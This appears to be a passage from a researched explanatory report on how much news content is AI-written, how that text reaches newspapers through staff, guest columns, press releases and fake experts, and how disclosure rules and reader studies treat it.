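The threshold makes a much bigger difference for guest columns. Under RuntimeWire's rule, Semafor's result would be between 3.2% and 16.1%, which could be above or below RuntimeWire's 11.2%. The exact figure depends on how many of the 40 partly AI-generated columns are more than half AI-written. Semafor published its analysis code, so another journalist could probably find that number.

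Moving the threshold would reclassify few web articles. Graphite reports that Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of its articles and that GPTZero labelled 6.4% mixed, so most were almost wholly human or almost wholly AI. A website that publishes AI text to attract search traffic has little reason to pay someone to rewrite half of it. A senator or chief executive who submits a guest column is more likely to write some of it, and the newspaper then edits it.

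### How much the choice of articles matters

Graphite's 49.9% is higher than RuntimeWire's 11.2% mostly because the two studies sampled different articles. Many of the websites in Graphite's sample have no reporters or editors. The studies used similar thresholds, and Graphite found too little AI-assisted text for including it to explain a gap of nearly 39 points.

Even within newspapers, a different mix of articles could produce 11.2% without any change in how much AI people use. In the study by Russell and colleagues, science and technology made up about 1% of the articles, and 16.1% of those had AI text. Suppose an auditor had drawn a new sample from the same newspapers in the same summer, but had made 31% of it science and technology articles. With the same detector and threshold, the expected result would be

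0.31 × 16.1% + 0.69 × 9.1% ≈ 11.3%

Raising the share of non-English articles from 5% to 14% would have about the same effect. RuntimeWire's stricter threshold would require a larger shift than either, but the differences between owners and topics are big enough to produce one. For example, a sample with many articles from Boone's papers would have a much higher rate than one with many from Hearst's.

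### Has AI writing in newspapers grown since 2025?

Three of the news counts, about 7% in 2024, 9.1% in 2025 and 11.2% in 2026, were made too differently to show whether AI writing grew by about two points a year, doubled, or didn't grow at all. The first covers publishers worldwide on a single day, the second covers American newspapers over a summer, and the third covers a sample whose outlets and dates aren't public. The thresholds and probably the detector versions differ as well.

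Luck in the choice of outlets could also account for a gap of two points. The variation between newspapers makes it possible to estimate ρ, the correlation between articles from the same outlet. If the outlets' shares have an average of p and a standard deviation of s, then roughly

ρ ≈ s² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

For newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, Russell and colleagues report an average of 8.5% and a standard deviation of 16.1 percentage points, so

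ρ ≈ 0.161² ÷ (0.085 × 0.915) ≈ 0.33

This is slightly too high, because the share at a newspaper with few articles also varies by chance. A value of about 0.3 is still realistic. In the earlier example of 40 randomly chosen outlets, that value gave RuntimeWire's figure a 95% interval of 5.7% to 16.8%. The 9.1% is well inside that interval, so a second draw of 40 outlets could easily have come out below 9.1%.

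Data on other kinds of text don't settle the question either. Aerts reports that the share of press releases with AI text roughly doubled in the year to June 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. In Graphite's count of new web articles, the share has stayed near 50% over the same period. Both of these last two findings can be true, because the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages join or replace older ones without AI text. Newspapers started at a much lower level than web articles, with more room to grow, so a rise since 2025 is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a figure for it.

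The best place to look for a newer overall share is AI News Audit, the newspaper study's website. Its June 2026 update re-scored the articles with Pangram 3.3 and enlarged the opinion collection from 44,803 to 53,138 pieces. But it gives no new overall share for news articles, so readers can't tell from it whether the share has risen. The only percentage on the updates page is the original figure of about 9%, from Pangram 2.0.

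Anyone should be able to calculate newer shares from the downloadable data, but the first batch of articles and the update cover different parts of the year. The first batch runs from 15 June to 15 September 2025, and the update stops on 12 June 2026. News changes with the seasons, so a summer sample may have more storm warnings and fewer school board meetings than a winter one, and AI text is much more common in weather articles. A fair comparison would need articles from the summer of 2026.

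It should also use the same newspapers. Suppose one newspaper had AI text in 30% of its articles in 2025 and 33% in 2026. Checking it both years would show a rise of three points. If the auditor replaced it in the second year with a newspaper that uses no AI, the result would be a fall of 30 points, even though neither newspaper had reduced its AI use. Newspapers that closed or changed owners in between would need separate treatment, since a new owner may bring a new AI policy.

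Finally, the same version of the detector would have to score both years, with the same rule for counting an article. RuntimeWire could make this comparison with its own articles if enough of them come from the 1,528 newspapers in the 2025 study. It would need to pick out those articles, find others from the same papers in the same months a year earlier, and run both sets through Pangram together.

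## How does AI-written text get into news publications?

Some AI-written articles come from staff journalists who draft with a chatbot. Others come from guest columnists, freelancers and companies, and the editors who publish them may not know they were written with AI. Surveys show that most journalists now use AI tools, but only a minority use them to write.

### What the surveys measured

The figure that 82% of journalists use AI comes from *The State of Journalism 2026*, an annual survey by Muck Rack, a public-relations software company. Muck Rack surveyed 897 journalists, most of them in the United States, between 30 January and 2 March 2026, according to MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off*. The 82% is the share left after subtracting the 18% who said they used none of the tools Muck Rack listed.

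Among the journalists, 47% used ChatGPT, 22% used Gemini and 12% used Claude. The list also included transcription tools, which 40% used, so a reporter who has software type up her interviews but writes her stories herself counts towards the 82%.

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. Ten percent said they used AI for "generating first drafts of text articles" at least once a month. The survey's definition of AI included rule-based automation, so some of the 10% may have meant software that fills football scores into a template.

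Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) is probably the most useful survey of 2026 because Cision published the wording of its question. It asked 1,899 people in 19 markets how they had used generative AI tools in the past year. The most common use was brainstorming (48%), followed by research or fact-checking (43%). "Content creation" was at 27%, and 21% had used no such tools. Abramo (2026), in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*, writes that about a third had used none a year earlier.

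The 27% is an upper limit on drafting, since "content creation" could also mean writing a headline or a social media post, and respondents counted even if they had used AI for it only once in the year. It is also probably too high for American newsrooms. More than a third of Cision's North American respondents used no generative AI, compared with 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 11% in Asia-Pacific. The overall figure was 21%, so about half of the respondents or more must have been in Asia-Pacific. Cision also recruits from a database that includes bloggers and influencers.

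Medianet found a lower rate of overall use in Australia, where 54% of journalists used AI in 2026. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that, of 448 newsroom respondents in 86 countries, 52% named cultural resistance or scepticism as a barrier to wider use and 61% named a lack of skills.

The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The most common uses are summarising, drafting, transcription, translation and automating workflows. Large national outlets and well-funded digital ones built many of these projects, but Russell and colleagues found the most AI text at small newspapers. A small paper doesn't need such a project to publish AI text, because a reporter can use an ordinary chatbot.

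### Why 82% of journalists and 11.2% of articles can both be right

The surveys measure the share of journalists who use AI, which can differ from the share of articles that are AI-written, as measured in the audit. Suppose 100 journalists write 20 articles each a month, for a total of 2,000. If ten of them use AI for one first draft a month, 0.5% of the articles are AI-written. If those ten use it for everything they write, the share is 10%. If 27 journalists used AI for first drafts, each would need to use it for about eight of their 20 articles to reach 11.2%.

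Journalists who draft with AI can publish far more articles than those who don't. Suppose 99 journalists each write one article a day without AI and another publishes 52 a day with it. AI-written articles would then make up 34% of the total (52 of 151), but only 1% of the journalists would say in a survey that they draft with AI.

Surveys of journalists also leave out the executives, politicians and publicists who write some of what news publications run. So it isn't possible to predict an audit's result from the 82%, or to tell from an audit how many journalists use AI.

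### Quartz and its 52 articles in a day

The business news site Quartz published at least 52 articles under the name Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026, on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to the best dog breeds for children. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh (2026) reports that Tolomia produces nearly all of the site's daily news with heavy help from AI. Most of the site's articles are rewrites of other outlets' reporting.

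Waugh estimates the output at about 20,000 words a day. Over a ten-hour day, that is 33 words a minute, or an article every 11 or 12 minutes. Hardly anyone could find, read and rewrite sources at that pace all day, though many people can type faster.

Press Gazette also tested a few articles with a detector called Made By Humans, which rated two as entirely AI-generated and a third as mostly AI-generated (Hobson, 2026, *Quartz after the obituary*). Quartz has published thousands of articles by Tolomia, so these three results add little to what the pace already suggests.

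Quartz launched in 2012 and was known for original business journalism, but it never made money. Redbrick, a Canadian software company, bought it in 2025 and planned to combine it with Paved, its platform for earning money from newsletters. At the time, Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers. Its newsletters still appear to contain original journalism, and it recently launched a six-part investigative podcast. Waugh thinks the owner is prioritizing newsletters over the website because Google and social media now send news sites much less traffic.

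Hobson, who began following Quartz before it launched, can see a case for this, because cheap web articles might pay for original reporting elsewhere. But they might also ruin the reputation that makes people trust that reporting, and he doesn't know enough about Quartz's finances to say which is more likely.

The publisher is mainly responsible for this kind of production, since any publisher would notice 52 articles in a day under one byline. An editor can miss a single AI-written article from a reporter who normally writes her own.

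A site like this can also have a large effect on an audit. If an auditor collected one day's output from several outlets and got 412 human-written articles and 52 AI-written ones from Tolomia, the AI-written share would be 52 ÷ 464, or 11.2%, and one person would account for all of it. An auditor could avoid this by taking the same number of articles from each outlet.

### Newsrooms that say they draft with AI

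Nick Lichtenberg, a journalist at the business magazine Fortune, has been open about how he uses AI. He often uploads press releases or analysts' notes to AI tools, has them write an article, then edits and publishes it. According to a Wall Street Journal profile summarised in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI* (Roush, 2026), he produced more stories in six months than any colleague did in a year. The profile also reported that what it calls "AI-assisted" stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic over half a year.

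Lichtenberg defended his methods in an interview for the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*. He said he had worried at first about hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce, but saw more use for the tools once ChatGPT let him click through to its sources. His use of them varies. For some long features, AI helped him with transcripts and an outline, which would make those articles AI-assisted.

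Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk has given reporters an extra day for reporting in the field, according to Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees it. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that they still produce as many stories a week as before. "AI is the assistant, but it's not the journalist," she said. The American Press Institute, an organisation that supports news publishers, praised the editor Chris Quinn for his transparency but complained that he hadn't explained to readers how AI improves the journalism. The extra day would be a good answer to that complaint if Atassi's figure is accurate, though she runs the desk she is describing.

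Pangram would probably flag many articles from both newsrooms, but their editors have chosen this way of working and can answer for it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when individual reporters start using AI on their own. Russell and colleagues used Pangram to check about 20,000 articles by ten veteran newspaper reporters. It found AI text in none of the articles from before ChatGPT, 15.7% of those from 2023, and 40.4% of those from 2025. The researchers picked these ten because Pangram had already flagged several of their recent articles, so the group doesn't represent reporters in general. Even in this group, some reporters' rates had reached only about 2.3% by 2025. The reporters' natural style probably didn't cause the flags, since Pangram found no AI text in their older articles, but the results don't show whether their editors knew about the AI use.

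### A billionaire's column and a freelancer's pitch

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a guest column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The column criticised Druckenmiller's former colleague, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, over plans to hold down yields on US government bonds. The economist Claudia Sahm ran it through Pangram, which rated all of it as machine-written, according to *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point* (Pachal, 2026).

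Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he used AI to write his Wall Street Journal column. "Of course I used AI," he told NOTUS, according to its article *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He compared it to using a calculator for maths, and said he had checked the piece and stood by every word. His admission makes the column unusually good evidence, because most authors whose work Pangram flags either deny using AI or don't reply.

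Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, defended the column. He said the question was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. He added that the paper had known Druckenmiller for many years, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, took the statement as permission for opinion authors to use AI without disclosing it. LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, reports that some of the paper's reporters and their union worried about the precedent. In Semafor's check of guest columns, about 5% of the Journal's were almost wholly AI-written, somewhat above the average for the three papers.

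Critics mostly objected to the apparent lack of effort. Sahm joked that Druckenmiller "didn't even waste his time" writing up why Bessent was wrong. A journalism professor told NOTUS that using AI raised questions about how much thought had gone into the piece. Pachal observes that nobody argued the column was wrong.

Under Gigot's standard, the author is responsible for the argument and the editor is responsible for choosing the author. This can work for a famous investor whose views on bonds the editors have known for years, but it's much less useful when they don't know the author.

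Nicholas Hune-Brown, editor of the Toronto online magazine The Local, put out a call for stories about health care privatisation, where "health and money collide". Within a week, he received a flood of pitches from around the world, and one from a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee seemed promising. He later concluded that it had probably appealed to him because a language model was "remixing my own prompt", according to Roblog's *Investigating a possible scammer in journalism’s AI Era* (2025).

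Hune-Brown looked into Goldiee's other work and found that she had published fake stories with major newsrooms. In *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, Nuñez (2026) relates Hune-Brown's account that Goldiee disappeared after he called her and that outlets took her stories down.

An open call for pitches makes it easy to submit AI-written pitches, because it states the subject and angle the editor wants. Anyone can paste it into a chatbot and send the result within minutes, then do the same for 20 other magazines. Checking each pitch can take an editor hours, since she has to phone the people it quotes and read the writer's earlier work. A freelancer who invents interviews is responsible for the deception, but only the commissioning editor can catch it before publication, and several newsrooms evidently failed to do so.

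### How a press release becomes an article

Companies also send newsrooms a lot of text, and AI now writes much of it. Aerts found that 48% of press releases on PR Newswire contained AI text in June 2026, the peak of the period Pangram Labs studied. Over 12 months, Pangram found AI text in 61,523 of 178,672 English releases, or 34%. Of the releases with AI text, it rated 15,205 fully AI-generated and the rest mixed.

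The 48% and 34% figures aren't comparable with RuntimeWire's 11.2% because they include releases with only a little AI text. Aerts reports that the median flagged release was 52% AI-written, so at least half of the flagged releases, or at least 17% of all releases over the year, would pass RuntimeWire's half-AI threshold. If the same was true in June, the share that month was at least 24%.

AI use in the releases varies a lot by industry. In advertising, 64% contained AI text and 41% were fully AI-generated, while fewer than 5% of finance, energy and biotechnology releases were fully AI-generated. One issuer, HelloNation, which produces marketing articles for local businesses in the style of editorial copy, put out 2,198 of the fully AI-generated releases, about one in seven. Two cheaper distribution services, PRWeb and Newswire.com, had close to double PR Newswire's rate.

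Publicists' survey answers support the view that AI use is widespread. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) reports on a survey of nearly 1,000 communications staff. As with journalists, more of them say they use AI than Pangram's results for their text would suggest.

PR Newswire sends releases straight to newsrooms and financial terminals. What happens next determines whether a detector will flag the article:

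- A website can publish the release whole, and all of its AI text comes along.
- A reporter can copy some paragraphs and write others. If she takes 350 words from an AI-written release and adds 250 of her own, the article is 58% AI-written. It passes the half-AI threshold even though she has never opened a chatbot.
- She can use the release only for its facts, phone the company and write the story herself. A detector should then rate the article as human-written.
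- She can give the release to a chatbot, as Lichtenberg often does. The article is then AI-written even if a publicist wrote every word of the release.

Journalists rely heavily on this material for ideas. In Cision's survey, 66% named press releases, pitches and media kits among the sources they most often use to find stories. Cision owns PR Newswire, so it has reason to emphasise how much journalists need publicists. In Muck Rack's survey, 86% of journalists said at least some of their work began with a pitch, according to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026* (2026). Neither survey measured how much wording journalists copied.

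Many journalists would like to keep AI-written publicity out of their stories. Medianet found that 78% of Australian journalists were sceptical of AI-generated PR material, but only 48% said they could usually recognise an AI-written pitch. A reporter who copies two paragraphs from a press release often won't know whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Company material can also reach readers as an article. The Media Copilot, a news site about AI in the media, published Pangram Labs' study of press releases in November 2026 under the byline "Annamieka Aerts for Pangram Labs". Press Gazette put a "Partner Content" label on Mayhew's article about newsroom resistance to AI, which it published in association with FT Strategies, a consultancy that co-produced the survey. The byline and the label show readers that a company was involved. The company is responsible for the wording of such articles,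 and the publication is responsible for running and labelling them.

### Experts and authors who may not exist

Publicists also supply experts for reporters to quote. Some reporters post requests for comment on online platforms, and publicists answer them. In *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, Waugh (2026) reports that one such platform is struggling to keep AI-generated material out. He also identifies three other widely published experts, all promoted by the PR industry, who appear not to exist.

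A fake expert can get AI text into an article that a reporter otherwise wrote herself. Pangram would probably miss a 30-word AI-written quotation, and even if it caught the quotation, the article would fall below a half-AI threshold. Audits like RuntimeWire's therefore can't measure this problem. The reporter can prevent it only by confirming that the expert is real, for instance with a video call.

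Whole articles can have invented authors too. In a Walrus interview republished by The Local, the interviewer, Carmine Starnino, recalls that Sports Illustrated ran AI-generated stories by writers who didn't exist, with AI-generated portraits. The Arena Group, the magazine's publisher at the time, disputed part of this in 2023. It said the articles were product reviews supplied by an outside company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people wrote them under pen names. The Arena Group removed the articles and ended the partnership.

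Even if the publisher's account is true, the articles carried names and photos of writers who didn't exist, so readers had no author to question. The publisher relied on a contractor's word for how the articles were written. It is responsible for them because it published them under its own name without checking them.

A sparse author page doesn't show that a reporter is made up. Tolomia's page on Quartz has no photograph, biography or email address, but Waugh identifies the reporter as an apparent digital marketing expert.

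### Why it matters who supplied the text

The table shows which of RuntimeWire's review categories the main kinds of flagged article would probably fall into, and who could explain how the text was produced.

| Flagged article | Likely category | Who knows how the text came about |
|---|---|---|
| Story from Cleveland.com's rewrite desk | Public AI use | The reporter and the desk |
| Story by a reporter who uses AI on her own initiative | Staff | The reporter, perhaps not her editor |
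| Guest column like Druckenmiller's | Contributor | The author and any ghostwriter |
| Freelance article based on an AI-written pitch | Contributor | The freelancer |
| Sponsored article | Paid | The sponsor or its agency |
| Staff story with paragraphs from a release | Staff | The company that issued the release |

The last row shows a weakness in sorting articles by byline. A story mostly copied from an AI-written release counts as staff reporting, even if nobody on the staff used AI. Suppose Pangram flagged 60 of 1,000 staff articles, and 25 of the 60 were mostly copied releases. The flag rate for staff articles would be 6%, but the newsroom's own AI drafting would account for only 3.5%. Banning chatbots in the newsroom would not prevent the other 25 articles, but a rule against copying releases would.

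An auditor could check for this fairly easily by searching for sentences from each flagged article in the archives of PR Newswire and its competitors. A long match would mean a company probably supplied the text. The same search on other news sites could find columns that an executive's publicist had placed in several publications. RuntimeWire doesn't mention either search on its public page, so its staff category may include some copied releases.

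## Are readers told?

Readers seldom learn that a news article is AI-written. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles in which Pangram had found AI text, and only seven of the writers had disclosed it. European law has required labels on some AI-written news since August 2026, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for. New York's legislature has passed a bill without such a broad exemption, but the governor doesn't appear to have signed it.

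### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Each of the 200 articles came from a different newspaper. Russell and colleagues looked by hand for any statement about AI and found one from the author in 7 cases (3.5%) and from the publisher in 12 (6%).

The two figures seem to measure different things. The researchers also sorted the newspapers by policy: 12 allowed AI with disclosure, 2 prohibited it and 186 had no public policy. The last two groups total 188, the same as the number of publishers that disclosed nothing, so the 12 that did disclose were probably the ones with a public policy allowing AI. A reader who found such a policy would know that the paper may use AI, but not whether it had used AI in the article she was reading.

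Under one of these policies, journalists "must disclose the use of AI and its limitations to their audience". Even if all seven disclosing authors wrote for the 12 papers that allow AI, five flagged articles there would still have no disclosure from the author. Those five authors may have broken a rule, used AI in a way their paper exempts, or not used it at all, since some flags are wrong.

The two papers with a ban were the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student newspaper whose editors can fire staff for producing content with generative AI. Each was in the sample because it had published an article that Pangram flagged. The flagged text could have come from a contributor or a press release, so the flags don't show that anyone on staff ignored the ban.

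A newspaper without a public AI policy may still have an internal one, but many newsrooms are only starting to write rules. The Wall Street Journal's head of newsroom AI told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper drafted its first AI policy in 2023, when very few others had published theirs. *AI Literacy & Communication*, a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, cites a survey of journalists in the Global South in which more than eight in ten used AI for work, but fewer than one in five had an employer with a policy on it.

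RuntimeWire's public page gives no number for disclosures of AI use, although its review categories include "public AI use" and "unresolved policy questions." If its 144 flagged articles resembled the Maryland sample, about five would have a disclosure from the author. Allowing for sampling error in the researchers' 200 articles, the range would be about two to ten.

Taking one article per newspaper may have made disclosure look rarer than it is among all AI-written articles. Advance Publications publishes many weather reports and discloses that it uses AI for them. A sample with one article from each Advance paper would contain few or none of these reports, while a random sample of all flagged articles would contain more.

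The 200 articles presumably also included mixed ones, which made up 43% of everything Pangram flagged in the wider study. At that rate, about 85 of the 200 would be mixed. Some of the writers may only have had a model polish a few paragraphs, and not every newsroom would want to label that.

Russell and colleagues followed the output of ten veteran reporters over several years. None of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers, including one who had AI text in 90% of their 2025 articles. The researchers emailed every reporter in the group who had a public address and got no replies.

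In other cases, readers had reason to believe a person was writing to them. Russell and colleagues describe the Argonaut, an outlet in their sample, as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters. They also report AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, an advice column for people's private troubles.

Many of the articles that Pangram rated AI-generated also appeared in print. About 65 million Americans read printed newspapers often or sometimes, according to a Pew Research Center estimate that the study cites. Print readers can't paste a paragraph into a detector or click through to a policy page, so a disclosure on the newspaper's website doesn't help them.

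### One reworded paragraph under six policies

Suppose the reporter covering the swimming pool vote has a chatbot reword her 90-word paragraph on the pool's history and then checks the result. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on where she works.

The strictest newsroom policies would not allow the story. The science magazine Quanta's *AI Editorial Policy*, updated in March 2026, rules out stories "drafted or edited using AI tools" and requires contributors to tell their editors about any other use of generative AI. Undark, another science magazine, has an *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that bars text that AI has generated or line-edited (reworked to read better), even in a pitch. It allows light copy-editing, which usually means correcting grammar and spelling, so using AI to reword the paragraph would break the rule. Undark will not work again with contributors who submit articles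 that AI substantially produced.

The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", according to Semafor. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who had used a spellchecker. Writers make the declaration to the editors, so it doesn't inform readers. The Post has to trust the declaration or check it, and Pangram found AI text in 17 of the paper's guest columns in about a month.

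In August 2026, the Financial Times added a note to a published guest column because readers had asked whether AI wrote it. The paper, which prohibits AI in the writing process, conceded that the column had been shortened with an AI tool.

The Austin Chronicle, a weekly paper in Texas, adopted its AI policy in September 2026. Its editorial staff may not use generative AI to write stories, headlines, social media posts or newsletters, but they may use it to transcribe interviews and search large collections of documents. The paper promises to tell readers about any "meaningful" use. It also changed its submission forms to discourage AI-written letters and opinion columns.

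Raw Story, an American news site, is more permissive. Its journalists may use AI for background paragraphs, but a person must write the headline, the opening and the paragraphs most important to the site's style. The journalist named in the byline is as responsible for the AI-written sentences as for her own. RuntimeWire goes further. AI agents draft most of what it publishes, and it discloses this in production notes on individual articles.

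| Policy | Forbidden to AI | Open to AI | What readers learn | The reworded paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine | Drafting or editing stories | Other tasks under human supervision | Any "substantial" use | Forbidden |
| Undark | Generating or line-editing text | Light copy-editing, headline ideas, research | AI text used as an example in a story about AI | Forbidden |
| Washington Post, guest writers | Creating or "manipulating" a submission | Nothing in the text itself | Nothing from the declaration | Forbidden to guests; staff aren't covered |
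| The Austin Chronicle | Writing stories and headlines | Transcription, translation, document searches | Any "meaningful" use | Unclear, because the policy doesn't mention rewording |
| Raw Story | Headlines, openings and key paragraphs | Background paragraphs | A general notice in the policy | Allowed as background |
| RuntimeWire | No ban on drafting | Research and drafting | A production note on the article | Allowed, with the note as the place to mention it |

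Most of these rules depend on a vague adjective, so two honest editors could apply the same rule to the pool story and make different decisions. Quanta labels "substantial" use and admits that this isn't a specific term. One newsroom leader told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI use needs a label when it is "significant". Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the journalism institute wrote for newsrooms to adapt, singles out stories in which AI plays "a major role".

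Russell and colleagues suggest that newsrooms instead list specific uses of AI and the rule for each. Grammar and style checks might need no disclosure, summaries and deeper rewrites might need one, and generating full articles might be banned. They also want reporters to log their AI use and outside contributors to disclose theirs when they submit an article. A log would also let reporters show editors exactly what a chatbot had changed.

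An audit can't detect most breaches of the stricter policies. RuntimeWire's audit wouldn't flag the pool story, which Quanta forbids. It would flag a fully AI-written article even if RuntimeWire had followed its own rules in publishing it and told readers that AI wrote it.

### Europe's labelling rule and its exception

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires news organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

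Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers can avoid an AI label. The editorial exception is the one that suits an ordinary newsroom. An article needs no label if an editor reads it before publication and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, even if a chatbot wrote all of it. A European newspaper with an AI rewrite desk like Cleveland.com's could therefore publish its articles without any disclosure.

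The exception probably wouldn't help a newsroom like Redazione Zero, the Italian site whose AI agents publish stories without the publisher's prior approval. Its publisher could still argue that setting the agents' rules counts as editorial control. Ryan Merket argues something similar about RuntimeWire, saying that his editorial responsibility begins before an article exists. If regulators accepted this argument, the rule would hardly ever require a label on a professional news site. Article 50 also doesn't specify how carefully someone must review a text, so a publisher might claim the exception after a very quick read.

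These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. In June, members of the European Parliament approved changes to make compliance easier for companies, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), but the changes didn't postpone the disclosure duty for publishers. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported the day after the deadline that the obligations applied both to companies that provide AI systems and to organisations that use them. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) predicts that the rules will affect journalism significantly, though not immediately. For text, they may mostly change how newsrooms organise their checks, because a newsroom that can show a human review doesn't need to tell readers it used AI.

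### New York's unsigned bill

New York's FAIR News Act would require a conspicuous disclosure on news content substantially created by generative AI. It passed the state Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 dates its passage to 5 June 2026.

The bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defines "news media" as any publication or programming, and its definition of generative AI includes models that produce text, images, audio or video. One of its stated purposes is to protect the news workforce. *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that two entertainment unions, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, backed the bill. The unions may find labels useful partly because they make it more visible when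 software replaces writers.

By early December, nobody seems to have reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed or vetoed the bill, so it shouldn't be treated as law. She signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a November batch, according to Clark (2026) in *Full list*, but his public summary doesn't mention this one.

One of those vetoes may indicate how she will see it. Hochul rejected a different bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that the AI's answers may be inaccurate. Two legislators had introduced it after Meta's chatbot made up sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she called it "one-size-fits-all" and feared it would violate free-speech protections by covering artistic work that nobody takes as fact. Trade groups representing OpenAI,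 Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against it.

The first objection applies less to the FAIR News Act because the bill covers only news. But the free-speech objection could be stronger, because the state would be telling newspapers what to print. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, an opinion article from a think tank that favours limited regulation, calls the bill constitutionally suspect and unworkable, and argues that it would burden the smallest outlets the most.

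The point about small outlets has some merit. Somebody has to decide whether AI "substantially" created an article, and a newspaper with three employees can't easily ask a lawyer, even though a sentence at the top of the article costs nothing to print. But the Maryland study found the heaviest AI use at a minority of small newspapers, so exempting small outlets would leave out many of the articles the bill is meant to label.

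The European rule depends on whether somebody checked the text, while New York's bill would depend on how much of it AI created. The table shows how they would probably apply to three kinds of article, assuming each deals with a matter of public interest and the bill became law.

| Article | Label under Article 50? | Label under New York's bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's own story with one reworded paragraph, approved by an editor | No | No |
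| Chatbot's draft from a reporter's notes, checked by the reporter and approved by an editor | No | Yes |
| Story that AI agents write and publish without human review | Yes | Yes |

The second row probably describes many of the AI-written articles in professional newsrooms. European law lets the publisher decide whether to tell readers about them.

### What readers want to know

In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Russell and colleagues, 76% of Americans considered it highly important to be able to tell whether text comes from AI, and 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. In another 2025 survey, 19% of respondents were comfortable reading AI-generated news, and 30% were comfortable with a mix of AI and human work.

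These answers give editors reasons both to disclose AI use and to keep quiet about it. If knowing about AI makes readers less confident, many of them are relying on a mistaken belief about who wrote the articles, which the newspaper could correct. Readers are unlikely to discover the mistake themselves, since those without experience or other clues rarely recognise AI text. But a newspaper that voluntarily discloses its AI use may lose some of their confidence, while a rival that says nothing keeps it.

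Focus groups described by Poynter (2024) help explain the reaction. Many participants thought using a language model to write news was like cheating. One said they felt "deceived" by an outlet that passed off AI text as a writer's work when nobody had proofread it. A label would correct the false impression of who wrote the article but wouldn't address the lack of checking. Most participants wanted to know when journalists had used AI, but some didn't mind about simple, low-stakes uses.

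### Do labels reduce trust?

Experimental results are less consistent than the survey results. CNTI's review covers more than 20 studies of AI disclosure in journalism. In one experiment, the label "AI-generated" made readers rate an article as less accurate without lowering their trust in news or journalists. In another, a longer label saying that AI had worked autonomously made the content seem less trustworthy but no less accurate. A meta-analysis found that people considered AI-labelled content slightly less credible, but just as readable, accurate and fair.

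Believing that AI wrote a text affected most ratings more than whether AI had actually written it. The loss of credibility therefore seems to come largely from the label, so a newspaper couldn't avoid it just by choosing a model that writes better.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested this in a 2025 study with real AI-generated news articles. American participants trusted the labelled articles less, even though they didn't judge them less accurate or less fair. The drop was mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalism works, who are probably some of newspapers' best readers. Listing the sources behind an article removed most of the effect.

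Labels may do less to protect readers from persuasion. In another 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed AI-generated messages about public policy to 1,601 Americans. They told some that an AI model had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages changed people's support for the policies by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Labelling a guest column as AI-written would inform readers how it was written, but it might not make them more sceptical of the argument.

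These studies measure how people react to a few articles in a survey, so they can't show how regular readers would react to seeing the same label every morning for a year. One study in CNTI's review suggests that the negative effects may fade as people get used to the technology.

### The case against one label for everything

The strongest practical objection to a label such as "made with AI" is that it is too vague. It could mean that AI produced a transcript, corrected a comma or wrote the entire article. CNTI reports that people often misunderstand bylines such as "written by staff writer with artificial intelligence (AI) tool" and tend to overestimate how much journalists use AI and how independently it works. A general label on the pool story could therefore make readers think that a chatbot had written all 600 words, when it had reworded 90.

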